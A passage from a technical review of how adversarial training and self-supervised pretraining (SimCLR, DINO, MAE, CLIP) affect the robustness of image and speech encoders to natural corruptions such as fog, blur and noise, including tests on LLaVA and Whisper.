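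The theorem concerns only the surroundings of noisy pictures, so a defence could push errors away from clean pictures without reducing errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but was no better in noise. The theorem is also limited to Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to fog or blur.

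Adversarial training had mixed results on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. It raised average accuracy and beat training on Gaussian noise for every kind of blur. But it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the strongest setting of the low-contrast corruption, and it also did badly on images with severe fog.

### Fine patterns and coarse ones

Those two failures led to an explanation in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture and make up its large shapes and shading, while high-frequency patterns make up fine texture and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how much of the change from each corruption C is high in frequency:

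high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the fine patterns. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so compared with a natural picture it is rich in fine patterns. Blur removes fine detail, so its change also has a relatively large high-frequency share.

Low contrast is different. It pulls every pixel towards the average brightness m:

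y = m + c · (x − m), with c between 0 and 1

The change is therefore −(1 − c) · (x − m), a faded negative of the picture. It has the same mix of frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones. The smooth haze that fog adds is also mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine (high-frequency) patterns and more on coarse (low-frequency) ones, so it helps when noise damages the fine patterns and hurts when it damages the coarse ones. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate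 of the adversarially trained one.

A further experiment, which used no adversarial training, supports the explanation. A filter in front of a network let only coarse patterns through, and accuracy rose for noise and blur but fell for fog and low contrast, as before. The preference for coarse patterns that Nie and colleagues found in FARE's first layer may have a similar effect.

Frequency isn't the full explanation, however. If it were, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this and got the opposite result:

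| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog-like noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The second network had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, yet it was much worse in actual fog.

Adversarial training may also teach a network to ignore faint differences within a picture. A network trained with a budget of 4/255 learns to keep its answer when pixel values change by up to 0.016. If an object's outline differs from its background by 0.1 in brightness, reducing contrast to a tenth shrinks that difference to 0.01, which is within the range the network learned to disregard. An ordinary network can still respond to such a faint outline. Fog lowers contrast and adds haze, so this could also explain why fog-like noise was a poor substitute for fog. None of these experiments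 tested the idea directly.

### Harm on ImageNet

The early evidence that adversarial training helps against natural noise came from small images. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a gain from adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, on a reduced version of ImageNet, but later tests found that this variant did not make networks robust to attacks. Ford and colleagues could not test adversarial training on ImageNet itself because nobody had released a suitable network.

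Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of images correctly, compared with 29.1% for an adversarially trained one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%. Accuracy fell most on images with fog or low contrast.

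Much of this drop comes from lower accuracy on undamaged pictures. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean pictures, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. On corrupted pictures, the adversarially trained network kept 48% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary one kept 52%. If the adversarially trained network had also kept 52%, its accuracy would still have fallen to about 31.5%. Its lower accuracy on clean pictures therefore explains roughly three quarters of the difference between the networks on corrupted pictures, and its weaker resistance to corruption explains the rest.

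Universal adversarial training, in which a single perturbation has to fool the network on every picture, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 21.1% to 22.2%. With the three noise corruptions excluded, it lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 23.1%, so the gain came entirely from noise.

Training on noise does seem to protect slightly against adversarial attacks. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on strong Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under a very weak attack, with a budget of 0.001, rose from 18.1% to 28.1%. Adversarial training reached 58.5%.

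### The budget decides

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out a weakness in these comparisons. Earlier researchers had taken ready-made networks whose budgets other people had chosen to withstand attacks. A budget that is best against attacks may be far too large for natural noise. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with a range of budgets and compared the results with those of ordinary training:

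| Training | Test set | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | CIFAR-10 | not given | 73.8% |
| Adversarial, total length 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet-100 | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, best budget per pixel | ImageNet-100 | 86.5% | 47.7% |
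| Adversarial, best total length | ImageNet-100 | 86.3% | 48.4% |

ImageNet-100 consists of every tenth class of ImageNet. In the rows that give a total length, the budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, not the change to each pixel.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 8 points, while the usual 8/255 lowered it slightly. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger budget makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean pictures, and that this loss eventually outweighs the gain on corrupted ones. The result also helps reconcile the earlier findings, because the networks that lost the most accuracy on corrupted pictures had also lost a lot of accuracy on clean ones.

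The success with perturbations of length 0.1 fits the geometric argument. Training within that small budget helped even though the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are roughly ten times as long. On ImageNet-100, however, even the best budgets gained less than a point. Results on images of 32 by 32 pixels are therefore weak evidence of how much adversarial training would help the encoders in vision-language models, which use images of 224 pixels or more on each side.

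Adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length improved average performance in all four groups of corruptions (blur, noise, weather and digital). But performance on fog and low contrast still got worse, as in the earlier work.

Comparisons across these papers need care because saving a corrupted image as a JPEG can change a network's accuracy on it. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise directly but 10% on the published JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. The other two groups used the published files. Adding corruptions directly may overstate how well noise-trained networks would perform on compressed photographs.

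### Confidence and perceptual distance

Kireev and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 reduced it from 16.6% to 10.8%. On ImageNet-100, it rose from 10.0% to 12.4% with the per-pixel budget but fell to 9.4% with the limit on the perturbation's length. Better calibration would make a model's confidence a better guide to when it should decline to answer, but a low calibration error alone is not enough. A classifier that gives every class the same probability is useless, even though it is perfectly calibrated when the classes are equally common.

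They also tried to improve the attack used in training. Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look, since shifting a picture by one pixel changes many values but hardly alters its appearance. Perceptual distance compares what a network's intermediate layers compute instead:

d(x, x′)² = Σ α_l · ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖², summed over the layers l

Here φ_l is the output of layer l and α_l is its weight. Finding the worst picture within a given perceptual distance takes a lot of computation because each candidate picture has to pass through the network. Kireev and colleagues instead perturb the layer outputs directly, without requiring that any real picture produce the perturbed outputs.

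Their method reached 84.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, only slightly better than limiting total length. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for adversarial training on pixels and 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method. The method also added to the gains from AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simply edited pictures. On ImageNet-100, the strongest version of AugMix scored 59.3% alone and 61.1% with the new method. This improvement was small compared with AugMix's own gain of almost 12 points over ordinary training.

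### Overfitting to one strength of noise

Training on noise is a simpler way to make a model robust to noise than adversarial training, but Kireev and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how the noise is mixed in. When they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image, the network did best at almost exactly that strength and worse with stronger or weaker noise. They call this σ-overfitting.

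A network trained on noise with σ = 0.05 has trouble with weaker noise and clean pictures because it never trains on them. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all such noise has a length between 2.7 and 2.9, so the noisy pictures lie on a thin shell around the original, and the network never trains on anything inside it. Adversarial training with a budget of length 0.1 keeps every training picture within 0.1 of the original, and the network trained this way did not overfit in the same way.

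Leaving half of each batch clean mostly fixes the problem. Because the best strength of noise differs between the two schemes, Kireev and colleagues tuned σ separately for each:

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean / corrupted | ImageNet-100: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% / 74.6% | 86.6% / 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5% / 80.5% | 86.4% / 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2% / 85.0% | 83.8% / 55.2% |
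| Adversarial, best total length | 93.6% / 83.4% | 86.3% / 48.4% |

When half of each batch was noisy, training with simple Gaussian noise beat adversarial training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on ImageNet-100, though it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 2.8 points. The comparison favours Gaussian noise because it is one of the test corruptions and closely resembles two others. Some overfitting also remained, as the network's loss on ImageNet-100 was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at the stronger σ = 0.45.

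### Corrupted pictures in LLaVA

All of these tests used classifiers. The best evidence on a vision-language model comes from an appendix by Malik and colleagues, who applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the pictures that LLaVA received, using ordinary CLIP and several hardened encoders. They report how much each score fell between the mildest and the strongest severity:

fall = (score at severity 1 − score at severity 5) / score at severity 1

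The table shows the drops for COCO captions and VQAv2 answers as percentages. AdvXL-L is the encoder trained on perturbed web images from the start.

| | Captions: CLIP | Captions: FARE | Captions: AdvXL-L | Questions: CLIP | Questions: FARE | Questions: AdvXL-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 61 | 8 | 21 | 18 |
| Low contrast | 31 | 94 | 95 | 13 | 31 | 37 |
| Snow | 14 | 50 | 23 | 7 | 19 | 8 |
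| Defocus blur | 27 | 61 | 47 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| Glass blur | 59 | 70 | 52 | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Gaussian noise | 34 | 56 | 31 | 19 | 24 | 15 |
| Elastic distortion | 34 | 33 | 24 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Average of all 15 | 24 | 52 | 36 | 13 | 18 | 14 |

The web-scale encoders were more robust than the other hardened encoders to most types of corruption, but not to low contrast, where FARE's scores fell slightly less on captions and clearly less on questions. Malik and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the web-scale encoders are more robust to every type. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, stated more broadly that such encoders improve resilience to common corruptions.

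The results are much less favourable against ordinary CLIP, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing an encoder. On captions, FARE's performance fell less than CLIP's under only two of the 15 corruptions, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and its average fall was more than twice as large. AdvXL-L's performance fell less than CLIP's under five, including glass blur and two of the three kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise, where the theory predicts the greatest benefit, the two fell by nearly the same amount, 31% for AdvXL-L and 34% for CLIP.

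AdvXL-L did better on question answering. Its score fell by an average of 14% on VQAv2, compared with 13% for CLIP, and both fell by about 13% on OK-VQA. Without low contrast, AdvXL-L's average fall on VQAv2 would have been slightly smaller than CLIP's. FARE's average falls were larger than both models', at 18% on VQAv2 and 19% on OK-VQA.

### How to read the relative falls

These percentages measure each model's fall from its own score at severity 1, which Malik and colleagues do not report. Even this mildest level of corruption does some damage, so a model that lost most of its accuracy there could fall only a little further and might appear robust.

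On clean COCO images, captions scored 121.3 with CLIP, 108.7 with FARE and 120.3 with AdvXL-L. If corruption at severity 1 did not lower these scores, the three models would score roughly 104, 17 and 47 in the strongest fog, and roughly 108, 100 and 117 under the strongest JPEG compression. FARE would therefore still be behind CLIP under JPEG, despite its smaller drop. The true scores are probably somewhat lower, and the order under JPEG could change if severity 1 affected the models differently.

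The caption and question columns aren't comparable with each other either. A caption score can drop almost to zero when the model describes the wrong scene. On VQAv2, the language prior lets a model answer some questions correctly without using the image, which keeps accuracy above zero and makes every drop look smaller.

Differences of a few points may also be chance. The main experiments used 500 images per dataset, and if the corruption tests did too, a gap such as 15% against 16% is too small to interpret. AdvXL-L's slight improvement under JPEG compression is presumably chance too. The large gaps in fog and low contrast are much too big for sampling to explain. FARE's caption score falls by 61.42% under both defocus blur and motion blur, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

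### What the frequency account gets right and wrong

The results for fog and low contrast in LLaVA closely match those from CIFAR-10. Web-scale training did not fix the weakness to low contrast, which suggests that the weakness comes from adversarial training itself rather than from the narrow range of pictures in ImageNet. FARE and AdvXL-L were trained on very different data but with the same perturbation budget of 4/255. If adversarially trained encoders ignore faint differences, both should fail once contrast drops far enough, as they did.

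The results for blur contradict the frequency account. Blur mostly removes fine patterns, and adversarial training helped with every kind of blur on CIFAR-10. In LLaVA, however, defocus blur reduced performance far more with either hardened encoder than with CLIP. This may be because a hardened encoder already makes little use of the finest patterns and depends on somewhat coarser ones, such as the outlines of medium-sized objects. Strong blur would remove those too, leaving it with less usable detail than CLIP. Captioning may also require more detail than choosing between ten classes.

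Glass blur is different because its pixel swaps add false fine detail. AdvXL-L's performance fell less than CLIP's on all three tasks under this blur. The gap was largest on OK-VQA, where AdvXL-L fell 19% and CLIP fell 36%. An adversarially trained encoder should be good at ignoring false detail, which makes this one of the more convincing gains. It is also useful, since mild glass blur did unexpectedly large harm in VLM-RobustBench.

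Examples in the appendix show these differences in practice. As impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, grew stronger, LLaVA with FARE described a giraffe correctly at first, then as a zebra and finally as a dog. With the web-scale encoder, its description still included "giraffe" at the strongest setting. Malik and colleagues chose these examples and did not show the answers with ordinary CLIP, so the examples only illustrate the ranking of the hardened encoders.

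As with the clean scores, these tests lack ordinary encoders trained on the same images as FARE and AdvXL-L, so some of the differences may come from the training data. A smaller budget might also change the results. On CIFAR-10, it turned a loss into a gain, but the corruption tests on LLaVA included FARE only at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a version at 2/255, which would be the obvious one to test first.

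For now, someone who expects fog, poor lighting or out-of-focus pictures has no reason to replace CLIP with FARE. AdvXL-L is a more reasonable choice if adversarial attacks are also a concern, since its average performance drop on questions was close to CLIP's, but it dropped clearly more than CLIP in fog, at low contrast and under defocus blur.

### Adversarial examples in speech recognition

For sound, the attack changes the waveform or the spectrogram instead of the pixels. The simplest version takes one step that uses the whole budget, instead of PGD's several small steps. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, computed such examples throughout training and added them to the ordinary ones. Word error rates fell on two tests of noisy speech, Aurora-4 and CHiME-4. When they also trained the recogniser to imitate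 a second network, the relative reduction on Aurora-4 reached 23% (for example, from 10% to 7.7%). Adversarial examples account for only part of that reduction.

Keeping ordinary recordings in the training data may have helped protect accuracy on undamaged speech. But the models were small speech recognisers built for one task, so the result may not carry over to a model that answers questions about sound.

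### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training has a similar name but works differently, because nobody perturbs the input. The adversary is a second classifier, which tries to tell from the encoder's vectors what kind of noise a recording contains. Ganin and colleagues introduced the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). For speech, its objective is

min over the encoder and recogniser of [ L_words − λ · L_noise ]

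while the noise classifier separately minimises L_noise. L_words is the recogniser's loss, L_noise is the noise classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the encoder for vectors that make the noise classifier fail. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the noise classifier multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back, so one pass can train all three parts.

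If half the recordings are clean, half contain traffic noise, and the encoder's vectors hold no evidence of the traffic, the noise classifier can only guess. Its loss is then log 2, or 0.69, and the recogniser receives the same kind of vectors in both conditions. Training also needs the word loss, because an encoder could otherwise defeat the noise classifier by giving every recording the same vector.

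Serdyuk and colleagues (2016) applied this method to Aurora-4 in *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition*. It generalised better than ordinary training on noisy recordings, especially when the training data contained only a few kinds of noise. It addresses natural noise more directly than adversarial examples do, because it trains on the noise itself and no perturbation budget limits the size of that noise. However, it needs recordings labelled by noise condition.

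The method could also prevent an audio-language model from detecting that a recording is damaged, if the encoder removed all evidence of noise. Most of the models in Li and colleagues' tests already had difficulty detecting this.

### Whisper under noise and under attack

A model can resist natural noise without resisting attacks, as Whisper does. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web, without adversarial training, and it handles random noise and unfamiliar recordings well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked it with perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB. These sharply raised its error rate and could make it output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

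At 35 dB, the perturbation has about one three-thousandth of the power of the speech. Background noise at 10 dB has a tenth of the speech's power, about 300 times as much as the attack. Olivier and Raj also found that some recordings are easier to attack through Whisper's language detection, which runs before transcription. A perturbation that makes Whisper detect the wrong language can ruin the transcript without targeting any particular word.

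## Self-supervised pretraining on images

Much of Whisper's resistance to natural noise probably comes from its varied training data. An image encoder can also learn to ignore some kinds of damage during self-supervised pretraining, before anyone trains it for a particular task. It learns from exercises such as matching two altered copies of a photograph, and each exercise teaches it to ignore certain changes. Researchers choose those changes mostly to improve recognition of clean pictures, so protection against natural noise is largely a side effect.

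### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture. It crops both at random, flips some of them, shifts their colours, brightness and contrast, and blurs some of them. The network turns every view into a vector z, and the loss for one view is

L = −log( exp(cos(z, z⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(z, z_k) / τ) ), summed over all other views k in the batch

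where z⁺ is the vector of the other view of the same picture. The temperature τ sets how heavily the most similar wrong views count. With τ = 0.1, suppose the match has a cosine of 0.8 and two views of other pictures have 0.2. The loss is then 0.005. If a strong colour shift lowers the first cosine to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.55, and the next training step pulls the two matching vectors together.

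The encoder therefore learns to ignore moderate changes in position, size, colour, brightness and sharpness. The usual alterations don't include sensor grain, JPEG block artefacts or the swapped pixels of glass blur, so the loss never penalises an encoder for reacting to them. Some protection may carry over from one kind of damage to another, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Self-distillation

DINO, from Meta in 2021, needs no other pictures for comparison. A student network and a teacher network receive different views of one picture, and each gives probabilities for a long list of categories that nobody has defined. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's weights θ_t slowly follow the student's weights θ_s:

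θ_t ← m · θ_t + (1 − m) · θ_s, with m close to 1

Its successor, DINOv2, also hides some patches from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, write the loss as

L = −Σ p_t · log p_s (whole picture) − Σ p_t · log p_s (patches) + a term that spreads the vectors out

where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The views come from much the same alterations as in SimCLR, so DINO learns to disregard much the same changes, and DINOv2 adds missing patches. Neither trains on grain or compression. (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies FARE, the label-free adversarial training method, to DINO and DINOv2.)

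### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder, or MAE, fills in missing parts of a picture. Liang, Li and Marculescu (2022), in *SupMAE*, describe the usual version, which hides 75% of the patches. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, that means hiding 147 of 196. The encoder processes the other 49, and a small decoder predicts the hidden pixels. The loss covers only the hidden patches:

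L = average of ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖² over the hidden patches i

Here xᵢ holds the true pixels of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. This training makes the encoder very good at handling missing patches, but it doesn't teach the encoder to ignore blur. The hidden patches in a blurred photograph are blurred too, so the model predicts them better if the encoder's vectors record the blur.

After fine-tuning with labels, MAE, which is pretrained to predict pixels, did worse on corrupted images than DeiT, a model of the same size that learned from labels throughout. Liang and colleagues report a mean corruption error of 51.7% for MAE and 47.4% for DeiT, where lower is better. But MAE was more accurate on clean images (83.6% against 81.8%) and on unusually difficult photographs (35.9% against 27.9%). Adding a label-prediction loss to MAE's pretraining reduced its corruption error to 48.1%, close to DeiT's.

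### Captions and the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it matches a picture with its caption instead of another view. OpenAI altered the training pictures only by random cropping, so the loss never directly compares a sharp picture with a blurred copy. The captions may still make the encoder less sensitive to blur. If the web contains both sharp and blurred photographs captioned "a dog on a beach", the encoder has to place both near the same text. A caption such as "blurry photo of a dog" has the opposite effect, because the encoder has to record the blur to match it.

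Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked whether CLIP's robustness comes from its captions, its loss or its pictures. They measured effective robustness:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new test set − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

where β gives the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach on the new set when they match f on ImageNet. This removes the advantage of simply being a better classifier. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points and CLIP loses 6, so its effective robustness there is about 6 points.

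To test whether captions make models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on these captions and another on the pictures' ordinary class labels, and the caption-trained model was no more robust. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

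A second experiment used 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, a more varied collection. A CLIP model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues compared it with a SimCLR model trained on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one class name, which served as the label. The SimCLR model scored 35.7% and 18.8%, so both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. Contrastive models trained only on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness, so the contrastive loss is also unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the pictures matters most.

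The experiments support this well for new photographs, sketches and artworks. The evidence is thinner for artificial noise and blur, which Fang and colleagues deliberately left out. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares three encoders trained on captioned images under damage typical of particular fields, such as clouds in satellite pictures. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, although both use the same type of loss. Differences in training data could explain this, but the two models also differ in architecture.

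Part of CLIP's weakness to noise may simply come from how images are preprocessed. Before an image enters the encoder, software subtracts a constant from each colour value and divides the result by another. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that replacing CLIP's constants with those common in supervised models made CLIP encoders more robust to Gaussian noise. CLIP divides by about 0.27 and the supervised models by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as strong when it enters CLIP. However, the image signal is scaled up by the same factor, so the scaling alone doesn't explain the benefit.

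### Clean pretraining, damaged test pictures

Contrastive models beat supervised ones in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) when the damage came after pretraining. The researchers took encoders that had trained on clean ImageNet pictures, left their weights unchanged, and classified other datasets by comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours. With a ResNet-50 encoder, damage cost the two supervised models 40% and 41% of their clean accuracy on average, and the nine contrastive ones between 33% and 37%. Results for vision transformers were more mixed. The table gives the average share of clean accuracy lost, and the researchers count DINO as contrastive:

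| | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 27.1% | 32.3% | 49.0% |
| DeiT, supervised | 23.3% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| MoCo-v3, contrastive | 22.3% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| DINO | 20.1% | 20.9% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 27.2% | 20.0% | 29.0% |

MAE appears most robust on CIFAR-100 only because its clean accuracy was already low (53.7%, against 83.9% for DINO) and so could fall less. The gap between the two supervised models is also larger than the gap between DeiT and DINO, so the training recipe matters at least as much as the absence of labels.

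These tests contain no blur or noise. At least half of the damage comes from shuffling whole patches or the pixels within them, which cameras don't do. The rest is gamma distortion, which replaces each brightness x with x^γ. At γ = 5, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.03, so the picture turns very dark. At γ = 0.2, the same grey brightens to 0.87. On STL-10 with γ = 0.2, DINO lost 0.6% of its accuracy and DeiT 1.1%, while the other supervised model lost 7.2% and MAE 7.9%. DINO's training includes changes of brightness and contrast, which may explain its small loss.

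The researchers applied one fixed change to a whole dataset, apparently including the neighbours used for comparison. In ordinary use, a blurred picture reaches an encoder whose earlier examples were mostly sharp, which is probably harder to handle.

### Damage in the pretraining data

When the pretraining images are damaged, the order reverses, and self-supervised learning loses more accuracy than supervised learning. In the same 2022 experiments, supervised learning on damaged CIFAR-10 images lost 16.7% of its accuracy on average, while four self-supervised methods lost 20.3% to 25.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the contrastive method MoCo-v2 lost 28.0%. The paper reports a 6.65% loss for supervised learning on that subset, but its eight individual results average 11.0%, which is still far below MoCo-v2's loss.

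Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, found the same weakness with ImageNet-C damage, including blur and noise. They gave each training picture one fixed corruption and tested on pictures with the same type and severity of damage. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy in some conditions fell from about 80% at the mildest level to about 40% at the strongest. The accuracy of supervised learning, with the same alterations, fell much less and stayed fairly stable with fog and frost.

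The two papers therefore don't conflict. Both found supervised learning more robust when the pretraining data was damaged. Contrastive learning did better only when the encoder had trained on clean images and the damage came later. That is also the usual situation for CLIP or DINOv2 inside a vision-language model, although their web training images are not all clean.

Fixed noise harms contrastive pretraining by giving the encoder a shortcut. If a photograph always has the same pattern of grain, both of its views share traces of that pattern, so the encoder can use the grain to match them. A supervised model sees many pictures of dogs, each with different grain, and learns that the grain doesn't predict the label. More data helps the supervised model but doesn't remove the contrastive model's shortcut.

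Van Assel and colleagues prove this for linear encoders. Take an encoder that can keep only one of two features. One carries the signal, with a variance of 1, and the other only noise, with a variance of g. Ordinary alterations add a variance of 0.5 to the signal feature. Suppose training also adds fresh noise of the same kind to every view, with α² times the variance of the noise already there. With unlimited data, their formulas say that the encoder keeps the signal if

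α² > 0.5 for joint embedding, which includes contrastive learning and self-distillation

α² > 1.5 · g − 1 for reconstruction

Reconstruction works without added noise (α²) when the existing noise is weak (g = 0.2), but needs an α² above 5 when it is strong (g = 4), because the encoder has to store the existing noise in order to reproduce it. Joint embedding needs an α² of 0.5 in both cases. Supervised learning needs no added noise if it has enough data.

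Experiments with deep networks roughly agree with the linear model. Across three kinds of corruption applied to ImageNet images, average accuracy fell by 25.1% for MAE and 10.5% for DINO between the mildest and strongest levels. The test trained a simple classifier on frozen features, which puts MAE at a disadvantage because it normally relies on fine-tuning. MAE also differs from the linear model because it cannot predict independent noise in masked patches.

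In fog, adding the right noise to the views raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1% at severity 4, and that of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, from 43.5% to 70.9% at severity 5. Van Assel and colleagues report that added noise improved SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of damage type and severity. But they tried two strengths of noise for each combination, and if a gain from either counted, chance alone would produce an improvement in about two thirds of cases.

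The 2022 paper attributes its own reversal to a different mismatch. The experiment shuffled every picture in the same way, so the shuffling could not identify any particular picture. But it cropped the pictures after shuffling them, and two crops of a shuffled picture have little structure in common. Cropping before shuffling raised MoCo's average accuracy from 63.7% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% on clean data. In this order, MoCo lost about 6% of its clean accuracy and supervised learning lost about 8%.

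### DINO and CLIP as encoders

In most comparisons of CLIP and DINO, the two models were trained on very different data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained both methods on the same images with the same architecture, then tested vision-language models built on each encoder on 20 question-answering benchmarks. CLIP was better on questions involving text in images, and DINO was slightly better on mainly visual questions. DINO's vectors responded more to colour and style, and CLIP's to object categories and writing.

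That study used undamaged pictures. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested damaged ones in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, but on encoders without a language model. They damaged each picture at several strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting vectors. A radius of 0 means the damage does not change the encoder's output. DINOv2 had a smaller radius than CLIP for six of nine kinds of damage, including Gaussian noise, fog, glass blur and JPEG compression (0.038 against CLIP's 0.084). CLIP had the smaller radius for the other three, including defocus blur (0.108 against DINOv2's 0.146).

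A small radius may not indicate robustness if an encoder places all pictures close together, because small shifts then matter more. Dividing the radius by the typical distance between different pictures would make the comparison fairer. The same problem affects *Align & Invert* (2025), which found that DINOv2's patch vectors for 100 pictures changed little under blur and downsampling.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. Under glass blur, averaged over its strengths, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 59.0% and DINOv2's fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. Under defocus blur, CLIP lost 8.3 points and DINOv2 lost 4.4, even though a DINOv2 encoder had the larger radius. However, this DINOv2 model was bigger than CLIP and used a classifier trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP matched images with class names. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best result on ImageNet-C among the encoders it compares,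 including recent ones trained on captions, again with a trained classifier.

These results make DINO-type encoders promising for noisy pictures, but none of the studies compares DINO and CLIP on degraded pictures using the same language model. Such a test should include questions about text in the pictures, because DINO does worse than CLIP on these even when the pictures are clean, and reading is among the abilities that blur harms most.

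A pretrained encoder can also learn, without labels, to resist particular kinds of damage. Liu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 images so that it would give a JPEG-compressed copy nearly the same vector as the original. A second loss kept the vectors of clean images close to their old values. After fine-tuning, compression changed the vectors less, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) similarly trains an encoder on distorted images to match the vectors that a self-supervised model gives the clean versions.

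### Learning from denoised and then noisy pictures

Some fields have no clean pictures to learn from, for example when a telescope or a medical scanner always adds noise. Lu and colleagues developed a way to train DINOv2 on such data:

1. Train a denoiser on the noisy pictures alone. It takes two smaller pictures from neighbouring pixels of one noisy picture and learns to predict one from the other.
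2. Train DINOv2 on the denoised pictures.
3. Restart its training on the original noisy pictures, beginning from the weights it has learned.
4. Discard the denoiser.

A second version adds a frozen teacher from step 2. The teacher receives crops of the denoised image, and the student receives the same crops of the noisy image. An extra loss keeps the student's output close to the teacher's.

The hardest test added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, ten times the high setting in VLM-RobustBench, though later resizing averaged some of it away. After training on noisy ImageNet pictures, the models scored:

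| | Noisy pictures | Clean pictures |
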